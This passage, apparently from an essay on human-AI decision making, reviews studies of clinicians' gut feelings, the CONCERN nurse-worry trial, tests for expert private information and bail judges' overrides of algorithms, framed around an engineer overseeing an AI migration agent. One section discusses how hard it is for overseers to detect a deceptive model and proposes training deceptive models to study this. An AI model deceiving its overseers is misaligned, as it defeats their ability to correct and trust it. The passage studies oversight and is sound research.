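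Klein and Kahneman were closer on what to do with a hunch. Klein said that people should treat a gut feeling as an important piece of data and deliberately evaluate it before acting on it. Kahneman agreed that people shouldn't take intuitions at face value, but thought they have to follow them when there is no time for anything else. He also advised putting off intuition until the information is in, because an early impression affects how people judge everything after it. Klein worried that waiting would stifle insights. The timing matters in practice for an agent, because if it shows the engineer its "safe" rating before she reads the plan, she may never raise an objection she would otherwise have made.

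### Measuring doctors' gut feelings

Family doctors often sense that something is wrong with a patient before they can say what. Medical records later show whether the patient was seriously ill, so researchers have been able to measure how reliable these unexplained suspicions are.

*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) reported on 3,890 children who saw a doctor in Flanders with a recent illness. At the end of each visit, before any test results, doctors recorded whether the illness seemed serious from the child's history and examination, and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why. Hospital records later showed that 21 of the children had a serious infection.

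The doctors had judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, but six of these turned out to have a serious infection. Doctors had a gut feeling about two of the six, and about 44 of the 3,363 children without a serious infection. The feeling was therefore 25.5 times as common among the children with a serious infection as among the rest. This figure is the feeling's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a signal is if a claim is true than if it is false. A child's chance of having a serious infection was about 1 in 560 across the whole group, and 1 in 23 when a doctor had a gut feeling.

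Forty-four false alarms seem acceptable for catching two dangerous infections if each false alarm leads only to a second look. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague and clear instructions to the parents, and they warn that sending every such child to hospital could overload emergency departments. The estimated likelihood ratio is very uncertain, though, because it depends on two children (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 82).

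Studies of other patients have found weaker signals. In *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022) had 155 Spanish family doctors fill in a questionnaire about their gut feelings after seeing 1,487 adults with a new complaint. The doctors felt alarm in 22% of visits and reassurance in 75%. Among the patients whose records the researchers could follow, 64 were newly diagnosed with cancer or another serious disease within two months. The doctors had felt alarm about 59% of these patients and about 21% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 2.8.

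*Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) combined four European studies. The odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.24 times higher when the doctor had recorded a gut feeling (confidence interval 2.26 to 7.94). Results varied widely between the studies. Leaving out one Danish study of patients who had already been referred for tests removed this variation and raised the figure to 5.43.

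The largest study of children's coughs and chest infections, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018), is less encouraging. It followed 8,394 children at general practices in England. Doctors and nurse practitioners reported a gut feeling about a fifth of them, and those children were more likely to go into hospital in the next 30 days. The table compares the four sets of results.

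| Study | Outcome | How often clinicians felt alarm | Outcome after alarm | Outcome without alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Bruel and colleagues (children judged not seriously ill) | Serious infection | 1.4% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues | Cancer or other serious disease within two months | 22% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Friedemann Smith and colleagues (four studies added together) | Cancer | 18% | 6.3% | 1.7% |
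| Turnbull and colleagues | Hospital admission within 30 days | 20% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

A gut feeling that something is wrong seems to be most informative when doctors rarely have one. The Flemish figures in the table cover only children whom the doctor had judged not seriously ill, so each such feeling went against the doctor's assessment. But many of the English clinicians seem to have reported a gut feeling about any child who looked quite ill.

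### Whether the feeling adds anything

In the English study, the link between gut feeling and hospital admission disappeared once the researchers accounted for the child's age, temperature, wheezing and other recorded facts. The odds ratio fell from 2.47 to 1.11 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.89). The clinicians' feelings had mostly followed signs they had already written down, and the best predictor of a gut feeling was a crackling sound in the child's chest.

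So a gut feeling can be right and still be useless to someone who already has the chart. In the lens model, this skill would appear in G, the match between a person's rule and the world, rather than in C, which picks up what the formula lacks. The engineer's hunch would also be redundant if she were reacting to log entries that the agent had already read and weighed properly. Statistical tests can show whether an expert's decisions contain information beyond what is already recorded.

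Turnbull and colleagues also looked at children whom clinicians had rated as mildly ill despite a gut feeling, a group similar to the one in the Flemish figures. They found no clear link with admission, but the confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 4.13, so a fourfold effect remains possible. Their outcome was also broader, since it included admissions for croup and ordinary viral illness.

The other studies leave more room for private information. In Flanders, the features the doctors had recorded explained only about a third of the variation in their gut feelings. A history of convulsions had the strongest link with a gut feeling, but a parent's worry that this illness was unlike any the child had had before also had a strong one. In those cases, the doctor's feeling may partly have reflected what the parent knew. The Spanish result hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for age, sex,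 the type and length of the visit, and symptoms associated with cancer, but they did not adjust for what the doctor found on examination.

Doctors act on their gut feelings, which complicates all these results. In a Norwegian study that Friedemann Smith and colleagues reviewed, doctors investigated 89.5% of patients when they had a gut feeling about cancer and 30.6% when they didn't. More tests find more disease, which makes the feeling look more accurate. Treatment can have the opposite effect. In England, 82% of the children who aroused a gut feeling got antibiotics, compared with 26% of the rest. If the drugs kept some of them out of hospital, the feeling would look less accurate than it was. Turnbull and colleagues doubt that this happened often, because other research suggests that antibiotics rarely prevent such admissions. If they are right, clinicians were prescribing a lot of antibiotics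 because of a feeling that added no information beyond what was in the chart.

Experience had no consistent effect. Among the Flemish doctors, senior doctors reported fewer gut feelings, and theirs were no more accurate. In a Dutch study of cancer, 43% of the patients referred on a gut feeling by doctors with more than 15 years' experience had the disease, compared with 26% for less experienced doctors, though older doctors may also have older patients. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a study of children with fever, found that alarm was a poor guide to serious bacterial infection, particularly when it came from trainees. These mixed results are roughly what we would expect from Kahneman and Klein's account. A family doctor sees very few children with serious infections and may not hear what happened to the ones they refer, so twenty years of practice may provide little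 useful feedback.

A doctor's feeling of reassurance is the closest medical equivalent to a permission. In the study of feverish children, reassurance predicted that a child had no serious bacterial infection. In Spain, 97.5% of patients whose doctor felt reassured had no new serious disease two months later, compared with 95.4% of all patients. The reassuring cases therefore had roughly half the average risk, which might justify skipping a scan but would not make a dangerous action safe.

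### Nurses' worry and the CONCERN trial

Some hospitals let nurses call an emergency team because they are worried, even if the patient's pulse, breathing and blood pressure are still within limits. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 18 studies of what makes nurses worry. It sorted 37 signs into ten groups, including changes in breathing, agitation, the patient's own sense of doom, and the nurse simply knowing that something is wrong. Nurses sometimes worried before the vital signs changed, but it was unclear whether letting them call the team because of worry alone helped patients.

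A later trial tested CONCERN, a computer system that infers nurses' worry from how they keep records. A nurse uneasy about a patient may check vital signs every two hours when the ward's rules require it every six, or hold back a heart drug because the patient's pulse is lower than usual. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* notes that other staff rarely look at the comments nurses leave in the records. CONCERN combines such patterns into a green, yellow or red score, updates it every hour and shows it to the whole team. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021), reports that an earlier version was about as accurate as a standard warning score based on vital signs but detected deterioration 42 hours sooner.

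In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 hospital units in the north-eastern United States to see the score or carry on as usual. In the units with the score, 181 patients died in 33,024 hospital encounters, compared with 265 in 27,869 in the others. After adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the score. Patients also went home sooner, after an average of 158 hours compared with 173, and had slightly less sepsis. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, which the researchers attribute to staff acting earlier.

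Part of the difference in deaths could come from how the analysis counted them. It followed each patient only until the first bad event, so it would not have counted the death of someone who moved to intensive care and then died there, and the score led to more of these transfers.

Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* quotes Sarah Rossetti, who led the trial, as saying the system makes nurses' "expert instincts visible". The trial is good evidence that nurses' behaviour contains useful information and that showing it to colleagues can help patients. It is weaker evidence about intuition, because nobody asked the nurses whether they were worried or whether they could say why. A nurse who holds back a drug because of a slow pulse, for example, could easily state her reason. The comparison units had no CONCERN score, so the trial also can't show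 how much of the benefit came from the nurses' judgment and how much from a prominent warning on the screen.

CONCERN is a formula that uses human judgment as an input, as Meehl thought formulas could, rather than deferring to any single nurse. The researchers developed it on 217,166 past hospital stays with known outcomes. An agent could similarly notice that the engineer has opened the same log six times this week, but it would have only a few dozen migrations from which to learn what that means. People may also behave differently once they know a system is monitoring them. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) reports that the team had planned to update the model every three months in case nurses changed how they kept records, but an interim check at one site suggested that no update was necessary.

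### Rating what overseers do

The same two conditions can be applied to overseeing AI systems. The ratings below are inferences from those conditions, so measurements of overseers' accuracy should replace them where available.

| Task | Reliable cues | Prompt, clear feedback | Likely value of an unexplained judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a code change that will break something | Yes | Usually, within hours or days | High for familiar systems |
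| Spotting a code change that opens a security hole | Probably | Often late or never | Moderate at best |
| Sensing that a model is deceptive | Unknown, and may change with each model | Rarely | Low until somebody tests it |
| Predicting social effects decades ahead | Very weak | No | Close to none |

Programmers can develop good intuition by reviewing code, because the same mistakes recur, a reviewer may read thousands of changes, and a bad change often fails a test the same day. Even a rejected change can provide feedback, because someone can run it on a copy of the system. When an experienced reviewer says "I don't like this" about a familiar program, she probably has a reason, even if she can't identify it. Her intuition is less reliable for faults that stay hidden. If nobody attacks a security hole for five years, the reviewer who approved the code will count it as a success all that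 time. Her skill may also transfer poorly to code written by an AI system, whose mistakes may differ from the ones she learned on, and it may fade if she stops reviewing code herself.

An overseer who senses that a model is hiding something is in a much worse position, because she may read many of its answers but seldom finds out which were deceptive. When she catches a clumsy lie, she learns what clumsy lies look like, but she remembers the lies she misses as examples of honesty. This is what Hogarth calls a wicked learning environment. Developers may also train away the signs she has learned to notice, and each new model may have different ones. Auditors have similar difficulty detecting fraud, because fraudsters also try to make their accounts look normal.

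Researchers could improve the feedback by training some models to deceive, mixing them with honest ones and telling overseers after each guess whether they were right. This would show whether anyone can learn to sense deception, though perhaps only the kinds the researchers thought to build in. Until then, overseers have reason to investigate a model they feel is lying, but feeling that a model is honest is a poor reason to give it more freedom.

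**Long-run social effects.** Tetlock's forecasters did no better than newspaper readers on long-range political questions, despite their education, experience and access to information. An overseer who feels that a product will damage society in thirty years has no better cues than they had, and she will have retired before anyone can tell her whether she was right. She may well be skilled at short-term questions, such as how customers will react next week, and mistake that skill for this one. An agent has almost no reason to defer to her forecast for the sake of accuracy. It may still have to stop because the decision is hers, and some of her objection may be a judgment about what kind of society people ought to want rather than a forecast.

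## Testing whether an overseer knows something the AI does not

Even an expert who is less accurate than a formula can improve its predictions, as the lens model equation implies. So if the agent predicts failed migrations better than the engineer does, that alone doesn't show that the company can stop asking her.

### Why comparing accuracy is the wrong test

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show this with a made-up example in which an outcome Y has two causes and some random noise:

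Y = X + U + noise

Suppose an outcome is the sum of X, U and random noise. An algorithm has access only to X, while an expert can see both X and U. X is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 2, U anywhere between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The algorithm predicts X, which is the best it can do without U. The expert uses a cruder method. She counts each variable as +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative, adds the two, and makes random errors as large as the noise.

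The algorithm's average squared error is 1.33 and hers is 2.67. Rescaling her predictions to best fit the outcomes only lowers her error to 1.92. But her predictions reflect the sign of U, which no algorithm could work out from X. An algorithm that used both X and her predictions could cut its error from 1.33 to about 1.21.

Suppose a colleague of hers notices only the sign of X and makes random errors of the same size as hers. His average squared error is also exactly 2.67, so the two experts are equally accurate, but only she is worth consulting. Seeing U doesn't make her more accurate because she overreacts to it, treating its size as 1 when it averages only a half.

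### Swapping judgments between matching cases

The two experts differ only among cases with the same X, where her predictions still tend to be higher when the outcome is higher, while his vary at random. Alur and colleagues therefore test the null hypothesis that Y is independent of the expert's judgment, given X. If they reject it, the expert has information that no algorithm could get from X.

Their procedure, ExpertTest, has four steps:

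1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical or nearly so.
2. Add up the expert's errors on these cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the expert's two judgments. Add up the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and count how often the shuffled judgments have fewer errors than the real ones, deciding ties by a coin toss.

If the expert relies only on X, the information the AI has, then swapping her judgments between cases with the same X does not make them less accurate on average. So if the shuffled judgments almost never do as well as her real ones, she was probably responding to something outside X. The share of shuffles that do at least as well as her real judgments is the test's p-value, roughly the probability that she would do this well by luck if she relied only on X.

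Suppose the engineer privately notes whether she is worried before each of 20 migrations, and all 20 go ahead. An analyst then sorts the migrations into ten pairs, so that the two in each pair looked the same to the agent.

| Number of pairs | What happened | Her notes | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Both migrations went well | Any | None |
| 1 | One failed | Worried about both | None |
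| 5 | One failed | Worried only about the one that failed | Adds two errors |
| 1 | One failed | Worried only about the one that went well | Removes two errors |

Only the last six pairs matter, and there are 2⁶ = 64 equally likely ways to swap or not swap them. One arrangement has no pair the wrong way round, which is better than her result, and six have exactly one, which matches it. Counting half of the ties gives (1 + 3)/64, or about 0.06, which is suggestive but just misses the usual standard of 0.05. If she had got all six right, the figure would have been 0.008.

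Each swap that changes the number of errors either adds one missed failure and one false alarm or removes one of each, so the result doesn't depend on which mistake the company considers worse. The test also avoids a weakness of C in the lens model equation, because any rule based only on the recorded cues, however unusual, would treat two cases with the same cues alike.

### Patients with internal bleeding

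Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the gut who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard formula, rates such patients from 0 to 23 using nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and liver disease. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

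| Who or what decided | Patients admitted | Decisions correct | Patients with a bad outcome admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

ExpertTest gave strong evidence that the doctors knew something the score left out, even though, by these figures, a simple cut-off catches nearly as many dangerous cases as they did, with fewer unnecessary admissions. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2 (p < 0.001). With only 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1, as in the engineer's example, and the p-value was 0.061.

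The test doesn't show what the doctors knew. They may have asked patients about blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and are not in the score. An algorithm that read the whole medical record might find that information too, so the result shows only that the doctors beat any algorithm limited to the score's nine inputs.

Testing one engineer this way would take a lot of data. In the researchers' simulations, 25 pairs with one good and one bad outcome each were enough to detect an expert reliably only if she ordered about 75% of them correctly. With 150 pairs, ordering 60% correctly was enough. If one migration in 20 fails, only about one random pair in ten contains exactly one failure, so 25 useful pairs would take more than 500 migrations. The company could pool several engineers' records, but it would learn about engineers in general rather than about her.

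Pairing cases that are not alike enough can cause false alarms. In another simulation, the expert had no private information, but the researchers forced all 500 cases into pairs, even cases that were not much alike. The test wrongly detected private information every time. The same problem arises with an agent that reads every line of the logs, because no two migrations look identical to it. The analyst can instead pair migrations that the agent gave the same risk rating. This shows whether the engineer has information that the agent's rating doesn't capture, though a better agent might still extract that information from the same logs.

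### Using judgment only where cases look alike

A follow-up method shows where human judgment helps. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, start with a class of models that someone might realistically use, and sort cases into groups that these models cannot usefully divide any further. Formally, a group S is indistinguishable if every model f in the class satisfies

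|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

for some small α. In other words, none of the models' predictions vary much with the outcome inside the group. The method then fits a simple formula in each group that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgment alone. If her judgment has no relationship with the outcome in some group, the formula gives it no weight there.

The researchers prove that this reduces the average squared error in a group by at least 4·Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α compared with any model in the class, where Ŷ is the expert's judgment. Suppose that half of the migrations in one group fail, and the engineer objects to half and is right 70% of the time. The covariance is then 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.1, and the squared error falls by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21.

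A test of the method used 500 chest X-rays and eight leading algorithms that detect a partly or fully collapsed lung. Three radiologists were about as accurate as the algorithms overall. But in a group of 148 patients, 29.6% of the total, all eight algorithms classified every patient as having the condition. The radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the healthy patients in this group, though they missed between 7% and 27% of the ill ones.

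The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they were reading the same information differently, and a better algorithm might learn to do the same. The study treated the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer, so the result may partly show that radiologists make similar judgments. In a second experiment, which used real outcomes, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. An algorithm using 33 features of the photographs was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human guessers, but the human guesses still helped predict which groups had succeeded among photographs that the algorithm rated alike.

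The gains from using expert judgment can be small. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) sorted the same bleeding patients into seven groups. The doctors' decisions were informative within groups, but adding them to the predictions reduced the squared error on new patients only from 0.144 to 0.136, which could easily be chance. A policy that consulted doctors about one group and automated the other 86% of decisions reduced admissions among patients who did not need to stay from 77% to 54%. However, it caught only 97.4% of the dangerous cases, compared with 99.7% for doctors, and guidelines call for at least 99%.

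### Information that changes no decision

Even if the engineer knows something the agent doesn't, that knowledge may not change what the agent should do. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that a person's information is worth having only if it can change which action is best. They define "boundary regret" as the expected payoff of the best action after hearing from the person, minus that of the original action. They prove that the value of consulting the person equals the average boundary regret over everything the person might say.

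Suppose a successful migration is worth 1 unit to the company, a failed one is worth −19, and waiting is worth 0. At a risk of failure p, migrating is worth (1 − p) − 19p = 1 − 20p, so the agent should go ahead if the risk is below 5%. The agent estimates Saturday's risk at 2%. If the engineer's objection should raise that estimate to 4%, migrating is still worth 0.2 and the agent should go ahead. If it should raise the estimate to 10%, migrating is worth −1, so waiting avoids an expected loss of 1 unit. If she makes such an objection to one migration in ten, consulting her is worth an average of 0.1 units per migration. How far an objection should move the estimate depends on its likelihood ratio.

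Shah and colleagues tested the idea with a chest X-ray model and five radiologists, who each looked for five conditions. For each of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition, the researchers estimated how much the radiologist improved the model's predictions and how much that improvement was worth under three sets of costs. The last column of the table covers the 10% of X-rays on which the radiologist and the model disagreed most.

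| Treat the patient as ill if the risk is above | Correlation between better predictions and boundary regret | Strongest disagreements that were worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.48 | 11% |
| 1/6 | −0.05 | 28% |
| 5/6 | −0.11 | 97% |

The radiologists and the model stayed the same, and only the costs changed. At the highest threshold, the radiologist's opinion never changed the best decision in 18 of the 25 combinations, so the correlation comes from the other seven.

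This affects which cases people should review when they have little time. When both kinds of error counted equally and there was time to review 10 of every 100 X-rays, choosing those with the highest expected boundary regret led to about 9 more correct decisions than no review. Compared with no review, choosing the X-rays closest to the threshold led to 7 more correct decisions, choosing those on which the radiologist was expected to be most informative led to 5 more, and choosing at random led to 4 more. As in the earlier X-ray study, a decision counted as correct if it agreed with other radiologists.

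Boundary regret depends on accurate estimates of risks and costs. In a simulation, moderate errors in the estimated risks made between 23% and 51% of worthless opinions look valuable in some conditions. The method also assumes a fixed list of possible actions, but an overseer's hunch often suggests another one. Suppose the agent could run a fuller rehearsal that costs 0.5 units and would catch any fault. At a 2% risk, rehearsing is worth 0.98 − 0.5 = 0.48, less than the 0.6 from migrating at once. At 4%, rehearsing is worth 0.46 and migrating at once is worth 0.2, so a hunch that raises the estimated risk from 2% to 4% justifies a rehearsal even though it is too weak to justify stopping.

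### When nobody sees the outcome

All these methods need outcomes, but the analyst has none for the migrations the engineer vetoed. Researchers who study bail have the same problem, since they cannot observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date if released.

*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a decision-maker and a rival adviser, one of whom knows everything the other does and more. Observers see both choices but learn only how the decision-maker's choice turned out. If the two choose simultaneously, a scoring rule can eventually identify who is better informed. If one responds to the other's choice, no rule can do this in general. When the choice is between a safe option and a risky one, as with a migration, a rule can work if the adviser chooses first but not if the decision-maker does.

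This is a reason to have the agent and the engineer each record a rating before seeing the other's, which would also keep the agent's "safe" rating from influencing hers. The theorem doesn't quite cover their case, because each knows things the other doesn't. It also assumes that both care only about winning, which can lead to poor decisions. Babichenko shows that, with two options, no scoring rule that identifies the better-informed party can secure more than half the benefit of the best decisions, which is no better than choosing at random. An engineer whose job depends on her score might likewise choose her vetoes to look good.

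**Delayed outcomes.** Sometimes the company only has to wait to find out whether the overseer was right. The bleeding study needed 30 days, and database corruption usually shows up sooner. To learn about vetoed plans, the company could run them on a copy of the system, or carry out a few low-risk ones chosen at random. Waiting is less useful for security holes that nobody finds for years, and it is useless for forecasts about the distant future. The company may also have replaced the agent by the time the results arrive.

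**Cases with known answers.** The company could mix old plans whose results it knows with new ones and see which the engineer objects to. It could check her judgments of the old plans immediately, including those she would have stopped. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports a test of this kind. Fifteen website design specialists each looked at 50 pairs of web pages and guessed which version had done better in a real experiment with customers. Anyone who had studied the source of these experiments was excluded because they might have remembered the answers. The specialists were right 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing, and did no better when they were confident.

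A planted case contains only the cues that somebody put into it. If the engineer's hunches come from a colleague's evasive answers, she won't get them from an old plan on a screen, and the test will understate what she knows. It might also overstate her ability if the planted faults are more obvious than real ones.

The studies of doctors' gut feelings had clinicians record them before anyone knew the patient's outcome. This matters because people easily persuade themselves afterwards that they had a bad feeling about the case that went wrong. The engineer should log a judgment on every plan, including those she doesn't mind, so that the plans she objects to can be compared with the rest. The log should also contain the agent's rating and the information the agent had at the time. Otherwise an analyst might later credit the engineer with private information that the agent already had, or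 credit the agent with information it received only after rating the plan.

Several engineers who independently object to the same plan may all be making the same mistake. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Dooskin's fifteen specialists scored 0.53 with one another but −0.03 with the real results. Their majority vote got 24 of the 50 right. Their answers had a correlation of 0.54, which makes fifteen people worth about 15/(1 + 14 × 0.54) ≈ 1.8 independent ones. Two different AI models acting as judges also scored 0.74 with each other but only about 0.2 with the results.

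Dooskin's company sells software for predicting such experiments, and 50 pairs are too few to rule out slight skill among the specialists. But the gap between agreement and accuracy is large. The specialists had probably all learned the same beliefs about what makes a good web page. Engineers who trained together could likewise share beliefs about migrations. Disagreement is more informative, because if two engineers see the same plans and object to different ones, they can't both be right about most of them.

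Economists have designed ways to score people's reports without knowing the outcomes. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) describes "peer prediction", which uses the statistical relationship between different people's reports to reward honesty, and the "Bayesian truth serum", which rewards answers that are more common than people expected. These methods can give people a reason to report what they believe, but people can honestly report a shared mistake. *WOMAC* (2025) notes that work in this field commonly assumes that, once the truth is known, one expert's prediction provides no information about another's, an assumption that fails when experts share training. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that people can also collude, because matching answers earn higher rewards.

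### Private information shrinks as the agent reads more

U is whatever the overseer responds to and the agent cannot see, so it depends on the agent as well as the overseer. In simulations of the example with X and U, ExpertTest detected the expert's private information 94% of the time. When Alur and colleagues let the test match cases on U as well, the expert was just as skilled but U was no longer private, and the test reported private information only 3% of the time, about as often as it would by chance.

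In the English study of children's coughs, clinicians' gut feelings also stopped predicting hospital admission once the researchers accounted for the information in the chart. Turnbull and colleagues found the same when predicting whether a child would get worse and return to the doctor. An algorithm that had only the child's age might still have predicted much better with those feelings added.

The engineer's advantage could shrink in two ways. The company might give the agent new information, such as staff messages about last Thursday's change to the billing job. Or a better model might detect a pattern that the old one missed in the same logs. Neither would help the agent with things nobody records, such as a colleague's hesitation when the engineer asked whether the backup had finished.

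*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that when successive generations of AI systems score better on a fixed benchmark, this shows that the AI's own signal has become more useful, but that the value of assisting a person depends on how useful the AI's and the person's signals are together. A more accurate agent could leave the engineer with nothing to add, or it could improve on tasks she was never much help with and leave her contribution intact.

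The company therefore needs to test her track record again whenever it changes the agent or what the agent can read. If it has kept her old judgments and the outcomes, it can reuse them and have the new agent rate the same migrations using only the information available before each one. It must also make sure that the new agent was not trained on the results, because otherwise the agent will seem able to predict what the engineer had sensed.

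## What happens when people override algorithms

Overseers usually see an algorithm's recommendation before they decide, and a decision that departs from it is an override. The engineer's "don't" was an override because the agent had recommended going ahead. People who override an algorithm may be using private information, but they may also be acting on moods, fears or mistakes. Someone can therefore pass a test such as ExpertTest and still make decisions worse by overriding.

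### Bail judges

In the United States, a bail judge usually decides whether someone who has been arrested waits for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant on facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges, and recommended jail for about 16% of them. The judges could override it for any reason. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended jailing and jailed 12% of those it recommended releasing.

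Bail decisions are easier to score than most legal decisions. The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. At sentencing, a judge might override an accurate risk score to punish a serious crime. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that such motives make it hard to infer a judge's predictions from the judge's decisions.

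Bail researchers still see outcomes only for released defendants, which is called the selective-labels problem. They could assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score, but that assumes judges notice nothing useful beyond the score, which is what the researchers are trying to test. If they make no assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

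Angelova and colleagues solved the problem by using the way the court assigned judges. It ran day and night, and the judges worked rotating shifts, so a defendant's judge depended on the time of the arrest and not on the details of the case. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some judges released many more of them than others. The lenient judges' results show roughly what would have happened if the strict judges had released more people. The method has four steps:

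1. Choose a cut-off on the risk score, and take all the defendants below it. An algorithm with that cut-off would release all of them.
2. For each judge, work out what share of these defendants the judge released, and what share of those released went on to commit misconduct.
3. Fit a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. For example, if misconduct is 12% for judges who release 80% of the group and 13% for judges who release 90%, the line reaches 14% at 100%. That is the estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm decided.
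4. Repeat this for other cut-offs, then compare each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of all defendants.

The last step separates judges' skill from their leniency. A judge who ranks defendants by risk in the same order as the algorithm, but releases more of them, will do exactly as well as the algorithm would at that higher release rate. Judges can do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking defendants differently.

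The judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had released the same number of people at random, though this figure is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. If anything, the people the judges jailed were safer than the people they released. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among those released, and releasing everybody would have led to an estimated rate of 14.7%.

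The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck doesn't fully explain the differences between judges, because their results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half. The main finding also held up in several checks. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that, at least 87% still did worse than the algorithm. When the researchers used a more sophisticated algorithm, 95% of judges did worse than it.

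### What the better judges noticed

Angelova and colleagues split the 62 judges into two groups to find out what the better judges did differently. The better group included every judge whose estimated probability of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it was broader than the top 10%. Years of experience, political party and having a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

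Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated the facts it used in almost the same way. The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only those facts. The better judges outperformed their model, while the others did worse than theirs, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had. Whatever the judges added to the algorithm's facts therefore improved the first group's decisions and worsened the second group's.

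Some of it came from a written report that contained information the algorithm did not use. The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither is a strong predictor of risk. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people about whom court staff had noted a particular concern, although both predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money when deciding whether to require cash bail, while the weaker ones said they gave more weight to race.

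The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing the case of someone accused of a serious violent crime while out on bail, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants over the next four shifts, then went back to normal. Usually a different judge had released the accused person. The better judges showed no clear change. An engineer who has just read about another company's disastrous migration may likewise object to a good plan.

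It is hard to say how much of the better judges' skill was tacit. They usually decided from the written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to notice a defendant's manner. In a survey, they could name some of what they looked for. But they beat the algorithm by 1.5 percentage points, and a model of their decisions that included the extra facts in the report explained almost none of that advantage. The rest might be skill nobody has put into words, or ways of combining facts that the model missed. Some of it is probably luck, because the researchers used the same results to sort the judges and to compare them.

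### A trial in which the judge did better

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report a trial with results more favorable to human judgment. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomly chose which of 1,891 bail hearings would come with a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score, to either release the defendant on a signature or require a cash deposit. Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases where the judge had not seen it and in about 25% where the judge had.

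Seeing the algorithm's recommendation did not make the judges' decisions significantly more accurate. If the judges had always followed it, they would have predicted missed court dates and new violent crimes less accurately, mainly because the algorithm recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well without it.

Randomisation dealt with selective labels in a different way here. Nobody knows how many of the defendants who had to pay cash would have behaved well without paying. But the total number of defendants who would behave well without paying should be about the same in hearings with and without the score, so it cancels out when the two groups are compared. The score never decided a case by itself, so the researchers could calculate only upper and lower limits for comparisons with the score alone.

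The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that released the same share of people, while Ben-Michael and colleagues used the score's recommendations unchanged. The score recommended cash bail in about 36% of hearings, and the judges required it in about 25%. When most defendants behave well, a stricter rule leads to more unnecessary cash bail, even if it ranks people by risk just as accurately. The judges may therefore have been correcting a threshold that was too strict, without knowing more about any particular defendant.

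### Hiring managers and probation officers

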